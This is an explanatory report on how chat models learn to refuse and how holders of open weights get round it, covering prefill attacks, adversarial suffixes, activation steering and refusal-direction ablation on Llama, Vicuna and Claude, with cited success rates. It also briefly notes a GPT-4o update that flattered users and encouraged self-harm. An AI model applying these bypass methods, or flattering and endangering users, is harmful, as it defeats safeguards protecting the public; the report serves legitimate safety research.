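# Prefill attacks, refusal-direction ablation and abliterated Llama models

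## How a chat model refuses, and what holding its weights changes

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer users' messages and to decline some of them, such as requests for help with violence or crime. Some developers keep a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, on their own servers. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such models open-weight and points out that nobody can recall the weights after release. Llama, the model family that Meta has published since 2023, is open-weight and a standard test subject for research on refusal.

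Anyone who holds a chat model's weights can stop it from refusing, and two of the ways to do this need no retraining. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Refusal-direction ablation removes one component of the model's internal activity, on which refusal largely depends. Making that removal permanent by editing the weights is popularly called abliteration. Both methods use ordinary features of how a chat model produces text.

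### The reply is more text to continue

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. Software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the quantity as

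$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the probability that the model $M$ gives to token $y_t$ at step $t$, given the request $x$ and the part of the reply that already exists, $y_{<t}$. The reply so far is an input on the same footing as the request, and the formula has no term for who wrote it.

All language models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained on conversations, according to *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used model-running software. A chat template makes the sequence look like a conversation by adding fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the template for Llama 3. One marker opens the text, and each message then has a header that names its role (system, user or assistant) and a marker that closes it. The prompt always ends immediately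 after an assistant header, and the model continues from there until it generates the closing marker. Hugging Face warns that without this header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Only a few tokens of text mark where the model's reply starts, and whoever runs the software can add words after them. Hugging Face documents this as a normal feature. A programmer who needs an answer in a particular data format can supply its opening characters and let the model finish. A prefill attack does the same thing with an opening such as "Sure, here is".

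### Where "I cannot" comes from

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports using 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Pre-training produces a base model, which completes text and almost never refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares checkpoints from successive stages of training and finds near-zero refusal in the base versions and reliable refusal once instruction tuning is complete. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the smallest Llama 2 model on 330 harmful instructions. The base version gave harmful output for 68.6% of them, and the chat version for none.

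Refusal, then, comes mostly from the second stage, post-training, and within it from two techniques. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example requests with the replies it ought to give, and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. For a request $x$ and a target reply of $n$ tokens, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, this formula raises the probability of refusing words after harmful requests, exactly as it raises the probability of good answers after ordinary ones. It does not take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, puts the share of refusal pairs that often suffices at about 5% of the training set, enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. For Llama 2, Meta's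 staff gathered only a few thousand safety demonstrations before they moved on, as *Llama 2* (2023) records.

They moved on to preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons instead of model answers. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe behaviour, looked at several replies from the model and chose the safest. Meta then trained a separate reward model to predict such choices, and used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards replies with a high predicted score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage. Write $g(y)$ for the amount by which a reply $y$ has gained probability since then, on a logarithmic scale:

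$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, both relative to the frozen copy. In a safety pair, the preferred reply is typically a refusal. One recipe in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses a human-written refusal as the preferred reply and the fine-tuned model's own answer as the rejected one.

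Meta trained Llama 3 with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using safety examples in both. The team tracked how often the model's replies broke the safety policy (violations) and how often it refused harmless requests (false refusals). To reduce false refusals, they added borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. They also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and rewrote older training data to match it.

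Training of this sort makes refusals uniform. On 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The model refuses because training has made refusal wording more probable, not because a separate rule inspects requests and blocks them. This learned preference is strongest at the start of the reply, where much of the safety training seems to have had its effect, an idea known as shallow safety alignment. The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models, one of them a Llama, by three different methods and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the model computes a refusal.

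### Activations, layers and directions

Ablation acts on that computation, which takes place inside a transformer, the type of network behind all these models. A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token in the sequence, it keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, as described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, for example, use vectors of 2,880 numbers, with 36 layers in the larger model and 24 in the smaller, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

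Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network known as an MLP then processes each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

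The new vector is the old vector plus what attention and the MLP contribute. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The vectors are the model's activations, which differ with every prompt, while the matrices inside the attention and MLP parts are weights, which stay the same. Because layers only add to the stream, what an early layer adds remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

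A vector of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length 1, $\hat{r}$. Multiplying an activation $x$ by $\hat{r}$ entry by entry and adding the results gives the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$, which is how far $x$ extends in that direction. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4, −3) is longer, but its component along the same direction is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

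Many researchers think that networks encode concepts as directions in their activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In the classic example, repeated in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the word vector for "men" minus the one for "women" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", so that vector can stand for gender. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single activation as having components along thousands of such directions, where a large component means that the concept is strongly present. How literally to take this is debatable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that disagree about when two representations count as the same. Ablation needs only the weaker claim that changing the component along some direction changes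 what the model does, and Arditi and colleagues reported such a direction for refusal.

### What a host controls and a download does not

When a company runs a model on its own servers, training is only one layer of protection. The company can also screen requests and replies, verify who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

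Filters provide much of the protection against unsafe replies. Meta publishes a filter called Llama Guard 3, a small Llama model fine-tuned to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. In English tests on the largest Llama 3 model, Meta found that filtering both input and output cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests because Meta ran them on internal benchmarks.

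None of this binds a person who runs the weights on their own machine. Llama Guard is a separate program that they need not run. A business that builds a service on an open-weight model can use the filter to restrain its customers, but nothing obliges it to. No company sees the prompts either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is no central point from which a developer could observe how people use or adapt downloaded weights. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help to trace derivatives, or watch the modified versions that people post in public, but the framework considers these only partial aids. Developers also cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back.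 OpenAI acknowledged this when it released the model. Hardware is not much of an obstacle, since the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

That leaves the refusal training inside the weights, and a person who holds them can get round it in four ways.

1. Change the prompt. This is the familiar jailbreak, with role play, misleading framing or strings of characters that an algorithm has found by search. It needs no access to the weights, so users of hosted services can try it too. A local user can in addition delete the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.
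2. Fix the start of the reply. The weights stay as they were, and only the text after the assistant header changes. Local software always permits this. Some hosted services have offered it as well, and Qi and colleagues pointed in 2024 to such an option for Anthropic's Claude.
3. Edit the weights without training. Someone calculates a direction from the model's activations and alters the matrices so that no layer can write along it. Arditi and colleagues stress that this takes no gradient-based optimisation, the costly core of training, and no examples of harmful answers.
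4. Fine-tune the model on new examples, so that further training undoes the old. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, 100 harmful questions with answers and six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

This report focuses on the second and third of these, prefilling and weight editing. Fine-tuning is effective, but it requires a set of harmful answers and a training run. Prefilling requires only a line of text, and once someone has published an edited model, other users only need to download it.

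### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rules that the attacked model complied. If the judge counts 150 of 200 replies as compliant, the ASR is 75%.

An attack's measured success rate depends partly on how many tries the attacker gets. Struppek and colleagues test 23 prefill strategies with five variants of each, and count a strategy as successful on a request if any of its variants works. They report the success rate of the best single strategy and the share of requests on which at least one strategy worked. Suppose that two strategies each succeed on 60 requests out of 100, and that 40 of those requests are the same. The first rate is 60% and the second is 80%. To give the baseline the same number of tries, the team also put each request to the model 115 times without a prefill.

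Researchers must also choose how to judge whether an attack succeeded. Early studies often searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every reply without one as a success. Arditi and colleagues used this method too, but because it counts gibberish without an apology as compliance, they added a judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which is a second language model that reads each reply and classifies it. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 for the same job. Struppek and colleagues used two judges that scored replies from 0 to 1. By default, a reply counted as a success only if both scores were at least 0.8, meaning that both judges rated it substantially helpful for the harmful request. Judges can rate the same reply differently, so percentages from different papers are only roughly comparable.

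ASR does not show how much else about a model has changed. For that, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". After a harmful request, a chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its base model gives 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the chat model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Further into the reply, the chat model might give 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model 0.5 and 0.5, which reduces the divergence to about 0.02. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of the models. In the first example, the divergence of the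 base model from the chat model is about 1.36.

Safety training also uses KL divergence. The reinforcement learning that Rafailov and colleagues set out to simplify includes a KL penalty for straying from the original model. Research on attacks uses KL divergence in two main ways. Researchers compute it token by token between a base model and its chat version to find where in a reply safety training made a difference. They also compute it on harmless prompts between a model and its edited copy to estimate the edit's side effects. A value near zero means the edit has barely changed the next-token probabilities on those prompts.

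## 2023 to mid-2024: forcing the first words of a reply

Most attacks on chat models published in 2023 worked through the user's message. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this restriction makes sense for a hosted chatbot but not for an open-weight model, whose user can also write after the assistant header. They called the attack priming, though it is now better known as prefilling.

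### Priming Llama 2 and Vicuna

The team attacked Llama 2 chat and Vicuna, each in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Academic researchers had made Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama on conversations with ChatGPT. The team tested the models with 485 of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a collection that many later studies also use.

The model received each request in three forms: with no opening for its reply, with a simple agreement ("Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request), and with a longer opening that began to comply. A language model without safety training wrote the longer openings, taking about one second for each. Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, judged the replies, and one member of the team also judged those from the smaller Llama 2 model. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

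| Model and judge | No opening | Simple agreement | Longer opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, human judge | 0.4 | 35.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard | 0 | about 20 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, Llama Guard | 0 | 22.9 | 51.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, Llama Guard | 6.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna 13B, Llama Guard | 1.2 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

A simple agreement at the start of the reply was enough to make Vicuna comply, and the longer opening added almost nothing. The Llama 2 models often went on to refuse after a simple agreement, but did so much less often after the longer opening. Vega and colleagues suspected that differences in safety fine-tuning explain the gap. The larger Llama 2 model resisted better than the smaller one, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend.

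Llama Guard rated 31% of all the primed replies from Llama 2 7B as safe when the human judge had marked them as harmful. The team thought Llama Guard gave too much weight to phrases such as "I'm sorry" and too little to what came after them. The human judge also used a strict standard, counting a reply as harmful if it contained some harmful content, even if the model later withdrew it. Neither judge measured quality, and some of the "successful" replies contained only very general information, while some may have been wrong. The 90.9% figure therefore measures how often Llama 2 stopped refusing, not how often it gave useful help.

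Two months earlier, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had already forced affirmative openings on four open models in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*. They raised the scores of chosen tokens until the model was bound to pick them. They also swapped refusing words for their opposites later in the reply, so their success rates of 69% to 91% do not isolate the effect of the opening. One comparison comes closer to isolating it, because only the opening changed. Forcing "Sure" instead of "Sure, here is" cut the success rate from 69% to 33% on a community fine-tune of Llama 2, and from 87% to 56% on ChatGLM2, a Chinese model. On the other two models the drop was about six percentage points.

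### What a fixed opening skips

Normally the model draws its first token from $P_M(\cdot \mid x)$, the distribution over next tokens given only the request $x$. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model starts work at token $k+1$. In the notation of Struppek and colleagues, that token comes from

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

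The attack fixes only the first $k$ tokens of the reply. The model samples each later token as usual, based on the request, the fixed opening and whatever it has added since.

Those are the draws at which a chat model usually refuses. To see why losing them matters so much, take a particular harmful reply $h$ and split its probability after the first $k$ tokens:

$$P_M(h \mid x) = P_M(h_{1:k} \mid x) \times P_M(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{1:k})$$

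The first factor is the chance that the model opens with those $k$ tokens. The second is the chance that it continues with the rest, once it has opened that way. Safety training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the model begins a compliant reply once in a thousand times, and that nine in ten of those replies continue to a harmful answer. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. A prefill supplies the opening tokens, which replaces the first factor with 1 and raises the chance to 0.9, even though the model is still just as unlikely to open with "Sure" on its own.

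The formula still allows the model to refuse at token $k+1$ or later. Zhang and colleagues saw models do this, so they went on to replace refusing words. An affirmative opening makes a refusal less likely because people in ordinary text seldom agree to something and then immediately decline it. How much less likely depends on how safety training affected the later tokens, and in 2023 nobody had measured that.

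### Searching for a prompt with the same effect

The best-known attack of 2023 aimed at the same opening from the other side of the template. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the reply alone and added a string of tokens, an adversarial suffix, to the end of the user's request. They searched for a suffix $s$ that minimises

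$$-\log P_M(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x, s)$$

where $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is now a target, "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to open with the target. In terms of the two factors above, a suffix raises the first factor by changing the request, and a prefill simply sets it to 1.

In each round of the search, the program uses the gradient of the loss to pick single-token replacements in the suffix that might help, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best. The target restates the request after "Sure" to keep the reply on topic. With "Sure" alone as the target, a suffix might succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Targeting one specific harmful text would be too narrow, because a request has many possible answers and the model may be more likely to give a different one. The method also relies on Zou and colleagues'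 intuition that once a model begins to agree, it enters a kind of "mode" in which it goes on to produce what it agreed to.

The search found working suffixes for 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna. Suffixes built on open models also worked on models whose weights the team did not have, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. This transfer is the main advantage of a suffix, because an attacker needs only the user's text box to use it.

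For an attacker who has the model's weights, optimising a suffix is a harder way to get a harmful answer than prefilling. According to Vega and colleagues, an optimised attack takes one to two hours per prompt. Qi and colleagues later measured a success rate of 36.5% for suffixes on their 330 harmful instructions, using the smallest Llama 2 chat model, compared with 42.1% for prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer. The two attacks may work differently inside the model, since Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes also weaken the refusal direction in its activations.

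### Prefilling through a company's interface

Researchers had used prefilling against a hosted model by April 2024. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adapted their attack to what each model exposed. Where they could read token probabilities, they used a prompt template and a random search for a suffix that made a word like "Sure" more likely. As judged by GPT-4, this succeeded on every harmful request in their test for several models, including all three sizes of Llama 2 chat.

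Developers could not see token probabilities through Claude's interface, but they could write the beginning of Claude's reply. Anthropic documented this feature, called prefilling, as a way to get "better steerability". Andriushchenko and colleagues combined prefilling with their prompt template and repeated attempts, and reached a 100% attack success rate on all the Claude models they tested.

That figure is for the combination, so it does not show how well prefilling would have worked alone. Repeated attempts raise any success rate. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant of the models, and in its case the judge also counted some replies that were not really harmful as successful attacks. Still, the result shows that the weakness was not limited to small open models or to Meta's training.

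Vega and colleagues had noted that a service can protect itself by accepting text only for the user's part of the template and adding the rest on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't impose this restriction, because the template runs on the attacker's machine. Soon after Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, the testing company Haize Labs showed that inserting a short text between the prompt and the reply was enough to draw harmful content from the model. The Decoder's *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue* contrasted this with the model's good scores on standard safety benchmarks and Meta's extensive safety work before the release. Tests that let a model generate its own first words could not have revealed the problem.

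*No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) compares Vicuna-13B with Wizard-Vicuna-13B, its counterpart without safety training, and finds that the training gave no protection against prefilling. However, one pair of models is limited evidence for such a harsh conclusion. In tests by Vega and colleagues, Vicuna had complied about 85% of the time when its reply was prefilled with a simple agreement, while Llama 2 had shown some resistance. Judging the effect of safety training more fully required comparing a properly safety-trained model with its base version, one token at a time.

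### How far into the reply safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues made that comparison in June 2024 and found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. They started from the observation that two stock phrases opened 96.1% of Llama 2's replies to harmful requests. If such phrases provide most of the protection, a base model with no safety training should also look safe when its replies are made to start with them.

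The team therefore used prefilling for the opposite purpose, forcing base models to begin with a refusal. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful instructions that still led to harmful output.

| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
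| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When replies were made to open with a few words of refusal, the Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, close to the chat model's zero. Pre-training text is full of refusals, and the words after "I apologize, but I cannot" almost never give the person what they asked for. Vaguer openings such as "I apologize" reduced harmful replies less, because a person or a base model can apologise and then help anyway. Base models evidently know how to continue a refusal but don't usually start one themselves.

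This proves that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training takes it. For that, the team needed to look at what chat models do after a harmful opening. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. At each position in each answer, they gave the chat model and its base model the same request and the same harmful text so far, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

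$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and its base model was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next word much as its base model would.

The divergence between any two models could also fall because the next word gets easier to guess as the text gets longer. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who saw the difference between base and chat models shrink with length in conversations unrelated to safety. But the decline is not inevitable, since divergence at later tokens was much higher after Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples that start to comply and then refuse.

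Prefilling gives the most direct evidence because it measures what the model writes, not only what it predicts. The team started each reply with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and let the smallest Llama 2 chat model continue. The attack's success rate rose from near zero without a prefill to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the rise in attack success came by the fifth prefilled token, and the curve is nearly flat from the twentieth. The remaining 43% of replies are harder to interpret because GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a success, so they can include feeble answers as well as refusals. Llama 2 had some defence beyond the opening of its reply, but it was much weaker than the model's behaviour in ordinary use would suggest.

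The same idea explains two attacks in which the attacker writes none of the reply. One is to make the software's choice of tokens more random and sample repeatedly until the model happens to start with something other than a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that start. In tests by Qi and colleagues, this attack reached a success rate of 54.9% on Llama 2. The other is to fine-tune the model on harmful examples. During one such run, the loss, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens. The success rate was 22.4% after two updates and 76.4% after four. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions, set highest for the first five tokens, held the final rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the early tokens matter causally.

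In the version published in 2025, Qi and colleagues wrote that the notion does not explain every vulnerability. They also wrote that earlier attacks, including priming, had exploited the effect before anyone named it.

### Why training settles for the opening

The usual training methods all produce refusals that depend on only the first few words of the reply, although none of them requires this. The reasons differ somewhat between methods.

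In supervised fine-tuning, the example replies to harmful requests are refusals from the first word. Qi and colleagues observe that no human annotator would naturally write a reply that starts giving instructions for a crime, then stops and declines. So the fine-tuning data never includes a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer, and the loss doesn't directly train the model on how to proceed from there. The model instead continues the answer, as it learned to do in pre-training.

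Training also changes the model less at the later words of a refusal than at the first ones. If the model already gives the right token a probability of $p$, training pushes up that token's score with a force of $1 - p$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request. The push is 0.98. A few words later, after "I cannot fulfill your", it might give "request" a probability of 0.97, and the push is 0.03. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this pattern in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the base model gives every later token of a reply a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, then the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so training can hardly change them.

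Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. They reasonably argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where there are many ways to say the same thing, and present the result as a softer version of their assumption. But at 0.5, training still pushes towards the right token at half the maximum strength. Predictable wording can explain why later tokens get less training, but it cannot by itself explain why they get so little at the positions that prefilling targets. The missing examples look like the bigger cause there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* likewise traces the problem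 to a training signal that weakens along the reply and leaves later positions close to the base model.

Reinforcement learning scores whole replies rather than single words, but it scores only replies the model itself generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a reply with a harmful opening, so the reward model almost never penalises what would have followed.

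Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derived how strong the training signal is at each position. Let $h_t$ stand for the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. (The request is left out of the notation.) The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

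The second term in the covariance is the change in the weights that would make token $y_t$ more likely. The formula therefore measures whether the choice of token at this position affects how harmful the reply is. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position gets no signal.

A hypothetical model opens half its replies with "I", which all turn out harmless, and half with "Sure", which all turn out harmful. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. No later token changes it, so all of the signal falls on the first token. Young calls the last position that still affects the outcome the harm horizon, and proves that the gradient beyond it is exactly zero. In less clear-cut cases, the signal at a token weakens as the token accounts for less variation in harm.

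From this Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, and that better optimisation will not deepen it. The mathematics supports this only if the early tokens of the replies a model produces in training settle whether those replies are harmful. If a model often started to comply and then refused, the same opening would have both harmful and harmless endings, and the later tokens would receive a training signal. Nothing in standard training encourages this behaviour, but the theorem does not rule out an objective that would, and Young derives one.

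Preference training with DPO is unusual because the rejected reply in a safety pair may be a complete harmful answer, with harmful text well past the opening. But the loss depends only on the probability of the reply as a whole. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, and a reduction at any token affects the loss equally. Making the first token of the rejected reply a thousand times less likely lowers the sum by 6.9, about as much as making each of fifty later tokens 13% less likely. The first change is easier to learn because suppressing one word rules out every reply that begins with it. As the gap between the two replies widens, changing anything else reduces the loss less.

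Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and all the remaining tokens, given the first, a probability of 1. The answer as a whole would have a probability of 0, which is a perfect score in training, but anyone who forced the first token would get the rest of the answer.

### Later chances to refuse

A model with deeper safety training would need some chance of refusing after a bad start, but it would not have to be sure of refusing at any single point if it had enough opportunities. A toy calculation with invented numbers suggests how large the chance has to be. Suppose a prefilled reply passes ten points, such as the ends of sentences, where the model could stop and refuse, with the same chance at each. If that chance is 1%, about 90% of replies run to the end (0.99^10). If it is 30%, about 3% do (0.7^10).

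The calculation treats each chance to refuse as independent of the others, but Lyu and colleagues found that language models tend to continue the text already written, even when a short harmful passage interrupts a refusal that is well under way. A model that has passed several points without refusing is therefore probably less likely to refuse at the next. Even at 30% per point, about a third of replies would get past the first three points without a refusal, and by then they may already have given harmful information. The human judge in the study by Vega and colleagues counted such replies as harmful even if the model later refused.

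## 2023 to mid-2024: finding and removing the refusal direction

A prefill changes the text that a model continues but not the model's internal computation. In 2023, while some researchers were using prefills on Llama 2, others were altering its activations by adding vectors to the residual stream as it ran, a technique known as steering. The first steering attempts changed Llama 2's multiple-choice answers much more than its written answers. By April 2024, a related method had stopped refusals in models from four developers.

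### Steering Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery (2023), in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*, proposed testing a model's safety by steering its activations, instead of searching for prompts that make it misbehave, as testers usually do. Panickssery reasoned that if a small change to the activations brings out bad behaviour, some prompt could probably do the same.

The test used the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Claude 2 and GPT-4 wrote questions that each had a refusing answer and a complying one, and a script turned these into multiple-choice items. Panickssery averaged the difference in activations between the two answers to get a refusal vector, then subtracted it at various layers. The effect was clearest at layers 10 to 20 of 32. Llama 2 began to give opinions on political parties, list stereotypes and describe itself as conscious, all of which it normally declined to do.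 Many of the replies were muddled, and most of the published examples concerned opinions or the model's own feelings, not dangerous requests. One reader also asked what it would prove if subtracting the vector failed to change the model's behavior, since nobody knew how much prompting effort a given strength of subtraction was equivalent to.

A fuller study followed in December. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, from pairs of prompts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. For a set $D$ of such pairs, the vector at layer $L$ is

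$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \big[\, a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \,\big]$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at the answer letter, $p$ is the question, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the letters for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not. The team added a multiple of $v$ at every token after the user's prompt.

Steering worked on multiple-choice questions. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average probability of the refusing option was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Steering barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's written replies. GPT-4 rated how strongly they showed refusal on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average was 4.62 without steering, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. Larger multiples of the vector might have had more effect, but they made the text worse, so the team kept them small.

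Vectors the team computed from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so some of what these vectors capture must exist before safety training.

### From six attention heads to one feature

In *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, Arditi and Obeso (2023), whom Panickssery was mentoring, tried to find the parts of the model that produce refusal. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all asking how to make something, such as a bomb or a pie. They measured refusal by the model's score for "Sorry" as the next token minus its score for "Sure". Then they copied single activations from a harmful run into a harmless one and checked whether the measure rose.

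The researchers unexpectedly found part of the signal at the start of the template marker that closes the user's message, in layers 5 to 15. They traced most of it to attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying the output of six heads at that position made Llama 2 resist explaining how to make a pie, and doubling their contribution made the refusal explicit. The model could still identify the topic. When the researchers objected that pies are harmless, it offered to discuss healthier ones.

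The reverse experiment failed. Llama 2 still refused harmful requests when Arditi and Obeso switched off the six heads or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless prompt. The six heads were enough to cause a refusal, but the model had other ways to produce one. Arditi and Obeso could suppress refusal, however, by averaging the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting that vector from the residual stream.

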